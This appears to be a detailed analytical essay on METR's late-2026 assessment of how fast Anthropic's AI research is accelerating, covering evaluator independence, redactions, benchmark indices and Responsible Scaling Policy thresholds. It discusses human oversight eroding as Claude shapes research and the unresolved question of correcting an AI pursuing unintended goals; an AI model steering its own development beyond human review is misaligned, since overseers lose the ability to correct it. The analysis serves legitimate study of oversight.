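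In September, before the assessment appeared, Gyges replied to Amodei's promise to embed evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR was too small for the job and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission is the most serious of the conflicts, because it would remain even if METR bought its own tokens and moved to another building. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR may well meet the financial part, but its most valuable work requires data that only Anthropic can provide, so it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic if it hopes to get access again.

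None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and there is some evidence that it did not. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and in May it had publicly criticised how Anthropic handled a staff survey. Its November estimate of the pace of progress was higher than Anthropic's public statements had suggested. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they went looking for it. But the finding did little harm to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani pointed out. Investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast.

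### The argument over secrecy

Brinsa complained that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". He also worried about delay. If a model helps to build its successor, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure are when outsiders could have intervened, and that time may shrink as development speeds up.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but she thought they should not have to trust the investigators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies could more easily pick the friendly one. Publishing the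 evidence would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who could be harmed in a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from developing AI faster.

Cotra was giving her own views, and she accepted that evaluators would have to make some redactions to protect intellectual property. She cited METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example of what was achievable. METR had not shared its prompts or code, but she thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, a standard the November assessment fell well short of.

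Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This defence is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. Cotra argues that publishing more detail would help all the companies become safer, because they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. But a detailed account of why Anthropic's research had sped up might mostly teach its rivals to speed up too, so people who want AI development to slow down have a reason to accept some of the secrecy. However, a company protecting its lead would redact the same passages as one trying not to fuel a race, so readers can't tell from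 the redactions alone which motive Anthropic had.

Mowshowitz, who fears that the race could end in human extinction, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that lawmakers should want to see the full report and everything else the company and Amodei know. A subpoena would legally require Anthropic to hand over information, whereas METR needs the company's permission. Competitors need not see the details if lawmakers kept the documents confidential.

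On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. He gave the company a week to hand over the complete report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

White (2026) refused on 4 December, giving one general reason for all the redactions rather than explaining each one. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

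Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing sensitive material but argued that it did not prevent private disclosure to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

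The narrower request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. Anthropic says it is worried that other developers would learn from the missing details, but they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed inside the committee. Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, though Anthropic had already accepted some of that risk when it showed the evidence to METR.

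## November 2026: what METR found about who does the research

People were still directing the research at Anthropic in October 2026. METR concluded that AI could not yet make contributions that were both "highly significant" and "fully autonomous" to the most important parts of model training. Brinsa notes that most of what METR described was AI helping people with their research, and that research done this way was moving about twice as fast as before. METR also saw nothing obvious that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That is a little surprising, because if people still make the important decisions, they might be expected to limit the pace.

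### What AI could not yet do

METR's finding is about what AI can do, which is harder to establish than what it does. If Anthropic never let Claude run an important training project alone, there would be no successes to find, however capable Claude was. METR did not run the unreleased models, so it could not set up such a project itself. But Anthropic's researchers have a strong incentive to hand over a project as soon as a model can manage it. If they had no good example, that is decent evidence that AI couldn't do the work, at least not without more preparation than anyone had tried.

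METR's phrase "highly significant" has no numerical threshold, so deciding which contributions qualify is a matter of judgement. One natural measure is the compute multiplier, a term that Cotra says Anthropic has sometimes used for improvements in algorithms and model design. A change that makes training 2% more efficient has a multiplier of 1.02, and few people would call it highly significant, though a 50% improvement surely is. But thirty-five separate 2% improvements would together double the efficiency of training, because 1.02^35 is about 2. AI could therefore make a large difference through many small, unaided improvements without making one that met METR's description. If Anthropic is right that most progress in AI is incremental, the limit METR found is less of a barrier than it sounds.

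"Fully autonomous" is harder to define. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find a better way to filter training data and comes back a week later to a tested method. Claude designed and ran all the experiments, but the researcher chose the problem from many the laboratory could have worked on. This work is fully autonomous on a loose reading, but not on a strict one that also requires Claude to choose the problem. Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models is ambiguous in the same way, because people had set the problem. If the researcher had pointed out midway that Claude was making an unfair comparison, the result would not be fully autonomous on either reading.

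Someone has to approve an expensive training run, but that is different from steering the research. If approval alone disqualified a result, no company with ordinary spending controls could have a fully autonomous contribution. Choosing one of ten proposals Claude has written is closer to steering, because the choice determines what the laboratory tries next. As AI does more, many cases will probably look like this, and careful observers could disagree about whether AI had passed METR's limit.

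The last part of the description, "the most important parts of model training", leaves out much of what an AI company does. It probably refers to pretraining and reinforcement learning, since METR had data on both. According to Bot Mutiny, METR did not give separate figures for how much faster each stage had become or how much AI had contributed to it, so outsiders can't tell whether AI is close to the limit in one stage and far from it in another.

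Anthropic's own examples help show where the line falls. When Claude traced the cause of the crashing training jobs, it repaired the training infrastructure but did not find a better way to train. Claude achieved its 52-fold gain in the speed test without help, but the code trained a small model and existed only for the test. A gain of even 20% on the code that Anthropic uses for its largest pretraining runs would be a much stronger candidate. A new mix of training data would be stronger still if Claude thought of it, tested it on small models and carried it through to a successful full-sized run, with people only approving the cost.

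A success of that kind is also what Anthropic would least want its competitors to read about in detail, so public evidence on METR's limit is probably scarcest where it matters most.

### The "signs of life"

Anthropic researchers used the phrase "signs of life", which in machine learning means a first weak result, enough to show that a method might work. Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Bot Mutiny reports that these signs suggested highly significant, fully autonomous contributions "could come soon", but its summary gives no example or date. METR held only about fifteen interviews in total, so the remark cannot come from many people.

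The staff's observations are better evidence than their predictions, because people who work with unreleased models every day are well placed to notice a change in what the models can do. But some weak early results turn into reliable methods within months, and others never do. Claude might, for instance, find an improvement on its own that holds up in a small model but disappears in a larger one, a problem Anthropic had already encountered in the April experiment.

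The prediction deserves more caution. Anthropic's researchers can see what outsiders cannot, which is how quickly the internal models have improved. But they also work for a company whose value depends on continued progress, and in METR's 2025 trial, skilled software developers badly misjudged how AI affected their work. "Soon" could mean three months to one researcher and two years to another. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's performance that might have helped narrow the timing, but withheld the details from the published assessment.

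The researchers METR interviewed thought AI might reach the limit soon. METR concluded that AI had not reached it by October and did not endorse the researchers' expectation. However, Bot Mutiny lists the chance that automation is closer than METR thought as one reason METR's estimate of the pace might be too low.

### How much of the work Claude leads

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It included a snapshot of all three from inside Anthropic. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, a figure that Campbell (2026) reported on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent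 of its AI R&D work*. Benjamin Todd based his forecast for 2027 on this internal data.

The 26% is the share of the work that Claude leads, so it leaves out work in which Claude carries out someone else's plan. The remaining 74% must include projects where people make the decisions and Claude does most of the labour, as well as projects where people also do most of the labour. The figure doesn't show how much there is of each. But Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May, so it must be doing a great deal of work on projects it doesn't lead. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't show how much, because one covers only code and the other covers research and development as a whole.

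Claude could lead a quarter of the research and still make no highly significant, fully autonomous contribution to the most important parts of training. One explanation is that a project leader can still take direction. A human project leader usually has a manager who sets the goal and decides whether the result is good enough, and Claude could lead a project in the same way.

Claude may also be leading the less important projects. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and Claude leads 26 of them, each of which makes training 0.5% more efficient. Together they make it about 14% more efficient. If a single project led by people makes training 30% more efficient, it contributes more than twice as much as all of Claude's combined. A percentage of the work is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible for the progress, unless the work is weighted by importance.

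The number also needs to be treated with care because Anthropic was measuring itself and could have motives for a high figure or a low one. A high figure advertises Claude and supports Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down, while a low one would make the company look more firmly in control. Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these. METR's assessment was supposed to check one related claim, about the split of computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about the claim.

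### Why METR saw no obvious bottleneck

AI might not keep speeding up research if computing power for experiments runs short, if the remaining improvements become much harder to find, or if people cannot choose and check experiments as fast as AI can run them. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the finding more cautiously, as "no obvious bottlenecks" that would prevent it over the next year.

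Diminishing returns are a serious possibility because a laboratory that works faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate. Unless computing power grows faster than before, AI has to provide more and more help just to sustain the new pace of progress. If returns were diminishing strongly, a laboratory's staff would get more help from AI every month, but improvements to training would arrive no faster.

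One way to check for diminishing returns is to compare the rate of algorithmic progress with the research effort going into it. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not let it describe them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's table of withheld evidence lists these estimates, along with key intermediate measures and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore lacks the figures needed to test METR's conclusion that returns were not diminishing strongly.

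Even with the figures, finding no obvious bottleneck would be weaker than finding that none exists. A company may not notice a constraint until it runs into it, as Anthropic found with code review. METR's interviews would have revealed the constraints that researchers already complained about, but the next one could be something nobody has had reason to complain about yet. The finding is still useful over a period as short as a year, because a constraint severe enough to stop acceleration within months would probably have already shown up in the data or the interviews.

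Mowshowitz goes further than METR. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that there is no clear bottleneck. METR's finding is about whether progress can keep accelerating, which could happen without AI taking over the research. Anthropic could go from twice its old pace to three times with people still choosing every important experiment, if each person could direct more work than before. To build its successor alone, AI would also have to become good at choosing experiments, and METR's finding is only indirect evidence about whether it will.

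If people's time for making decisions is not about to hold Anthropic back, then either each person can supervise much more research, or AI is going to take over some of the decisions. Both could be happening. The withheld analysis of bottlenecks might show which matters more. The difference is important because the first leaves people in charge of a larger operation, while the second gradually removes them from it.

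### What METR did not conclude

METR did not find that Claude was improving itself without people, and it did not say that full automation was nearly certain. It published no forecasts for future models, and the 2027 dates came from commentators.

METR also did not show that people could correct an AI system that had begun to pursue goals they did not intend. Correcting such a system is different from directing the research, and Anthropic measures the work that AI leads separately from how well people can oversee what its agents do and intervene.

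In its companion review, METR accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but that conclusion does not extend to a later model that could do the most important research alone. Anthropic was itself unsure whether people could still make AI pursue the right goals in that case, under full recursive self-improvement. In its June essay, quoted by The Decoder, it called this "something we are least certain about".

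METR's estimate of the pace might not show when AI starts making important discoveries unaided. The estimate comes from well-specified tasks with answers that someone can grade, and deciding which research to pursue is not that kind of task. Scores could keep climbing at twice the old rate both before and after the change.

### Directing the research or approving it

The same evidence could mean that people at Anthropic are firmly in charge and Claude is an extremely productive assistant, or that people's role is shrinking to picking from what Claude offers and approving the results.

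Good evidence supports the view that people are in charge. Claude led only about a quarter of the work in September, and METR found that the most important contributions still needed people. In Anthropic's test, when a researcher had made a good choice, Claude's suggestions rarely improved on it. The researcher who credited hiring for most of the faster pace also lends the view some support, because a company that could leave the thinking to Claude would have less reason to keep hiring.

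The case for a shrinking human role starts with how little of the old work may be left. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure probably overstates the gain in useful output, for the same reasons as in earlier polls. If it is right, though, Amdahl's law implies that the part of the job AI has not sped up was at most a twelfth of the original work, or about 8%, because that part still takes as long as it did before. With the lower uplift of 2.5 times that Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code, the limit would be 40%.

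That remaining 8% could still fill a researcher's entire week. Someone who used to spend most of their time writing code and waiting for bugs to appear would now spend all of it deciding what to try and what the results mean. They might well feel more in charge than ever, because they would do nothing but make decisions. That would be accurate, but so would an observer's conclusion that the human contribution was very small compared with everything Claude was doing.

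Approving each step of the research is no longer the same as directing it when the number of decisions grows faster than the time available to make them. For example, a researcher might have run four experiments a month and thought about each for ten hours. If AI lets them run 48 with the same 40 hours for thinking, each experiment gets 50 minutes. They can cope by thinking hard about the few that matter and letting Claude handle the rest, as a good manager would. But they then depend on Claude to tell them which few matter, so Claude is shaping the direction of the research even if a person approves every step.

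In June, Anthropic described its engineers as "directing and reviewing" the code Claude writes. Directing means deciding beforehand what should exist, and reviewing means accepting or rejecting the work afterwards. Reviewing can become a formality without anyone intending it, especially when there is a lot of work and it is usually good. Directing requires a person to understand the problem at least well enough to say what they want.

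The evidence supports the first description better for the largest decisions, such as what goes into a major pretraining run, and the second for the many small experiments that come before them. But the large decisions depend on the small experiments. If Claude increasingly chooses and interprets those experiments, people will make the final choice from options that Claude has narrowed.

More detailed records could settle much of this. Anthropic already searches its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when someone changed course. It could also count how often researchers reject or substantially alter what Claude proposes, and test whether the work turns out better when they do. A researcher who overrules Claude once in a hundred times is still doing something essential if that prevents a costly failed training run, but is only approving the work if overruling Claude makes no difference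 to the results or makes them worse.

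## November 2026: how much faster progress became, and how much of that is due to AI

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. Outsiders can examine much of the 1.9 estimate, because METR published a chart of the scores behind it. The 80% guess depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic withheld. A serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic sped up because it was late to exploit a training method that had already given OpenAI a similar boost in 2024.

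### How an index turns test scores into a rate

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. If one model raises the best score on a coding test from 40% to 60%, and another raises the best score on a mathematics test from 90% to 95%, the scores don't show which advance is bigger. A benchmark also stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

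Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models become capable enough to pass it. The expected score is

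1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. A model doesn't need to take every test, because the tests it shares with other models place it on the same scale.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88%, and one at 160 would score 98%. Each step is 10 points on the index, but the second adds far less to the test score.

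The index's units are arbitrary because Epoch AI chose convenient values for two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A gain of 15 points a year therefore means nothing by itself. But rescaling the index would multiply every slope by the same factor, so the ratio of two slopes would not change and can be used to measure acceleration. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with 50% success.

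Anthropic's version, the AECI, first appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that system card, reports that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with ECI scores.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic picked an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first. In April the ratio depended heavily on the breakpoint. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that it was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. The second choice left only about two months of data after the break, so one very good model could determine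 the slope almost entirely. METR had six more months of scores, which makes its estimate much more robust.

Shapes other than two straight lines could also fit. The candidates in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also include a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves. The choice affects what to expect next, because a kink would mean that progress moved to a higher speed and stayed there, while a curve would mean that it is still speeding up. A year of noisy scores from one company is limited evidence for telling them apart.

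### From 1.1 to 3

METR reported several estimates of the acceleration. The last column below converts each one into the time that a year of Anthropic's current progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
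| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 24 months |

METR's overall judgement is that progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) correctly treats this judgement as separate from the 1.9 figure, which was calculated from one index. METR's staff reached their estimate of about 2 after seeing all the evidence, including what they could not publish.

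The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores and assumes that METR's method is sound. Changing the method moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Still, every estimate METR reported was above 1, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is so much lower than 1.9. One is that the scores understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later speedup look too large. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores would have overstated the industry's earlier progress, and 1.4 would be too low.

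On METR's chart, Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so its earlier trend was about 15. If Anthropic's models also set the industry's pace in the recent period, a ratio of 1.4 means that the industry's best models had been gaining about 21 points a year before October 2025. Anthropic was therefore improving more slowly than the frontier, and part of its later speedup was catching up. Benchmark tuning could explain some of the 6-point difference, but only heavy tuning could explain all of it.

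Even the lower estimates exceeded what some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the unreleased models add

Before METR's report, the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, the smallest in the Claude range, had implied an acceleration of about 1.7. Mowshowitz attributes the rise to 1.9 to the additional internal models on METR's chart. The difference is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster Mowshowitz quotes, overstated the internal models' effect when he wrote that the acceleration is visible only with them, since the system card had already implied most of it.

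The internal models are more useful for showing what kind of change took place. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and then gained 30. Its pace might have doubled, in which case it would gain another 30 the next year, or it might have had an ordinary year plus one lucky jump of 15 points, in which case it would gain only 15 the next year. Mythos Preview looked a lot like a jump. It belonged to a new and larger class of model and scored far above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, but Opus 4.7, which was released later, scored almost on that line.

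The later scores don't fit a jump followed by the old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with different trend lines and finds that the scores could fit a jump followed by a somewhat faster pace. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster slope begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, the ratio is 1.69. Allowing for a jump therefore lowers the estimated acceleration, but most of it remains.

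The chart also gives some idea of how far ahead the secret models were. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. Another of dprkay's trend lines leaves out the Mythos models and rises by nearly 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. That pace cannot last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. A likely reason for the faster rise is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Some of the recent slope may therefore come from smaller models learning what Mythos could already do, which is real progress for customers but a poor measure of how fast Anthropic is making discoveries.

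dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the current pace, but that Anthropic reached it only recently and spent much of 2026 at about 1.5 times the old rate. The scores are too noisy to confirm this. If it is true, the average since October 2025 understates the speed at which Anthropic was moving by the time METR left.

### Tests that are too easy and too tidy

METR warned that the benchmarks behind the AECI are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. By the formula above, a rise from 50% to 51% on the imaginary benchmark with a slope of 0.2 adds 0.2 points to the index, or about five days of progress at 15 points a year, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.5 points, or about twelve weeks. So a few lucky answers or faulty questions near the top of a test can shift a model's estimated capability by as much as months of research would.

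Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem, as long as enough of them are still hard. Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that older models' scores also shifted slightly, presumably because Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company was also warning that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". Outside Anthropic, METR's testers found that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure too (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

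Saturation could bias the estimate in either direction. If a test has errors in its answer key, the best models hit a ceiling and the index understates their progress. If a company trains with its favourite benchmarks in mind, the index overstates it. dprkay also raises the possibility that the index might tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like, because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and companies train models in response to the latest benchmarks.

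The AECI's other limitation is that it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how closely progress on these tracks ability in messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

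A large gap alone would not cast doubt on METR's estimate, because models that were always 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks could still be improving at both twice as fast as before. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap grew between June and October, because OpenAI's horizon on real work lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, which Naam's data do not cover, its models' usefulness in real research has accelerated less than their benchmark scores.

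### The 80% guess

METR's attribution covers only the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. At the same 80% share, AI adds only 0.24 times the old pace if the true speedup is 1.3 times, and 1.6 if it is 3 times. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain both because the total speedup is uncertain and because METR has "substantial" uncertainty about AI's share. METR said it had no decisive evidence on AI's role.

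METR was much more confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster. Anthropic had been using more compute every year, which contributed to both the old pace and the new one, but this could explain the speedup only if compute had started growing faster. *Over eight months of progress in two* had raised that possibility in the spring. It guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10^27 calculations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend but possibly above Anthropic's own. METR saw the company's figures, so its answer should carry more weight than outside estimates.

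Ruling out faster growth in total compute doesn't rule out changes in how Anthropic used it, such as moving a larger share of training compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The company was also hiring. Besides the researcher who thought hiring was the biggest cause of the speedup, another of the eleven people METR quoted put it in the top two, as dprkay notes. A third gave a "favored interpretation" that Anthropic redacted, leaving only a note that it was a non-AI factor.

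Lorica reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Cotra similarly describes METR as finding that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI is probably the large majority of the reason it is still so fast. She adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this.

A mixed start was almost inevitable because models reflect research done months earlier. A model ready in October 2025 came out of research that people did earlier that year, with much weaker tools than they have now. Anthropic's researchers also said in April that they had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up in a finished model than improvements to later stages. If that is right, much of what Claude contributed in the summer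 of 2026 had not yet affected the scores when METR finished.

If other factors caused the speedup in 2025 and AI is sustaining it in 2026, as in METR's account, those factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. Otherwise the slope would have kept rising. This is possible, but it needs an explanation.

### Did reinforcement learning simply arrive late?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a simpler explanation after METR's report came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. It starts from an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the ordinary ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. METR's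 time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

nostalgebraist then looks at each company separately. The speedup of 2024 was really OpenAI's. Its models pulled ahead of everyone else's, so for a while the trend for the industry and the trend for OpenAI were nearly the same line. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Theirs came in late 2025, it is visible in the public ECI without any internal models, and it looks much the same: a sudden doubling of the slope, with a roughly straight line before and after. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's break. After both breaks it was again slightly faster, and so it caught up and took the lead.

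People credit coding agents with Anthropic's doubling, but nobody credited them with OpenAI's earlier one, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace once and AI assistance had then doubled it again, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original speed. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

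The objection is a good one, and it holds even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can do far more reinforcement learning by dividing the same compute differently. The AECI would also be especially sensitive to such a change, because it consists of checkable tasks, on which reinforcement learning works best.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the best public evidence against the strongest form of the objection. METR's earlier period began in March 2024, about when Epoch AI finds the first break, so most of the progress in it happened after reasoning models had already sped up the industry. If METR used the same dates for all developers, the frontier accelerated by a further 1.4 times on top of the 1.9 that Epoch AI measured in 2024, reaching about 2.7 times the original pace. That is more than one doubling but well short of the fourfold increase nostalgebraist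 would expect from two. nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic was always a little faster than OpenAI and that its lead now shows up in the industry's trend, but that lead would have to be about 40%, and 1.4 is itself a rough figure.

The objection also holds only if Anthropic waited to train models to reason at length on a large scale. It already had the method by February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model trained this way, eight months before its pace changed. METR received figures on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, so it could have seen whether Anthropic had waited.

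In any case, it is hard to deny that AI contributed. Combining Thomas Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift in the spring with Redwood Research's formula gives overall progress of about 1.4 times the old pace, which would account for a little under half of a 1.9-fold acceleration. That share is lower than 80%, but the calculation uses only public evidence, and Claude improved over the following months.

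Davidson also attributes some of the recent speedup to AI progress becoming easier to make, rather than to more research effort, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Cotra concedes something similar about the early months in her summary of METR's finding. METR and nostalgebraist could therefore agree that reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and still disagree about why it has continued.

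Reinforcement learning might also explain why the original causes would fade. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase on top of the growth in its total compute, but after that the share can only double once more. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for this reason once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget, and dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. Help from AI could have arrived just as that boost was running out. Both companies would then show one lasting doubling in the pace of progress, as nostalgebraist observes, even though AI kept up the pace in 2026. The public scores fit this explanation about as well as they fit nostalgebraist's.

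### What would separate the two explanations

OpenAI is the most useful comparison. It adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more before the break in Anthropic's trend, and its researchers now use coding agents heavily. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of its models a day in August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If agents speed up research as much as METR thinks, OpenAI's trend should bend upward a second time. If it stays on its trend line from 2024 for another year despite that spending, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely, unless the early boost from reinforcement learning is fading at OpenAI too.

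Anthropic's next few models will provide another test. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the slope should hold steady or flatten as the share of compute spent on it reaches its limit. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the slope should keep getting steeper, because each model helps researchers more than the last. Neither prediction is certain, because improvements also become harder to find.

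Anthropic could use its own records to settle more of the question. A chart of the share of training compute that went to reinforcement learning, even without units, would show whether a large increase came shortly before October 2025. Figures for pretraining alone would help even more, because better use of reinforcement learning can't make pretraining more efficient, while Claude can help with the code and experiments for both. If pretraining methods have been improving twice as fast as before, nostalgebraist's explanation can't account for that. METR saw measurements from both stages before it reached 80%.

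The most direct test would be for Anthropic to choose some research teams at random, have them work for two months with the Claude model of a year earlier, and compare how much they and the other teams improve training. This would hold back a lot of research, and the teams with the old model would hate it, but a company that expects to spend years making decisions about its own acceleration might accept two months of slower work by a few teams.

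## July to December 2026: whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic based the November determination on what it expected from future models, so it did not settle whether the pace METR measured already met the threshold. On a strict reading of the policy, that pace probably fell slightly short, but by much less than the uncertainty in the measurements.

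### Two ways to meet the threshold

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests for the threshold only in AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

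Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

A doubling in the pace of progress would also meet the threshold, on two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

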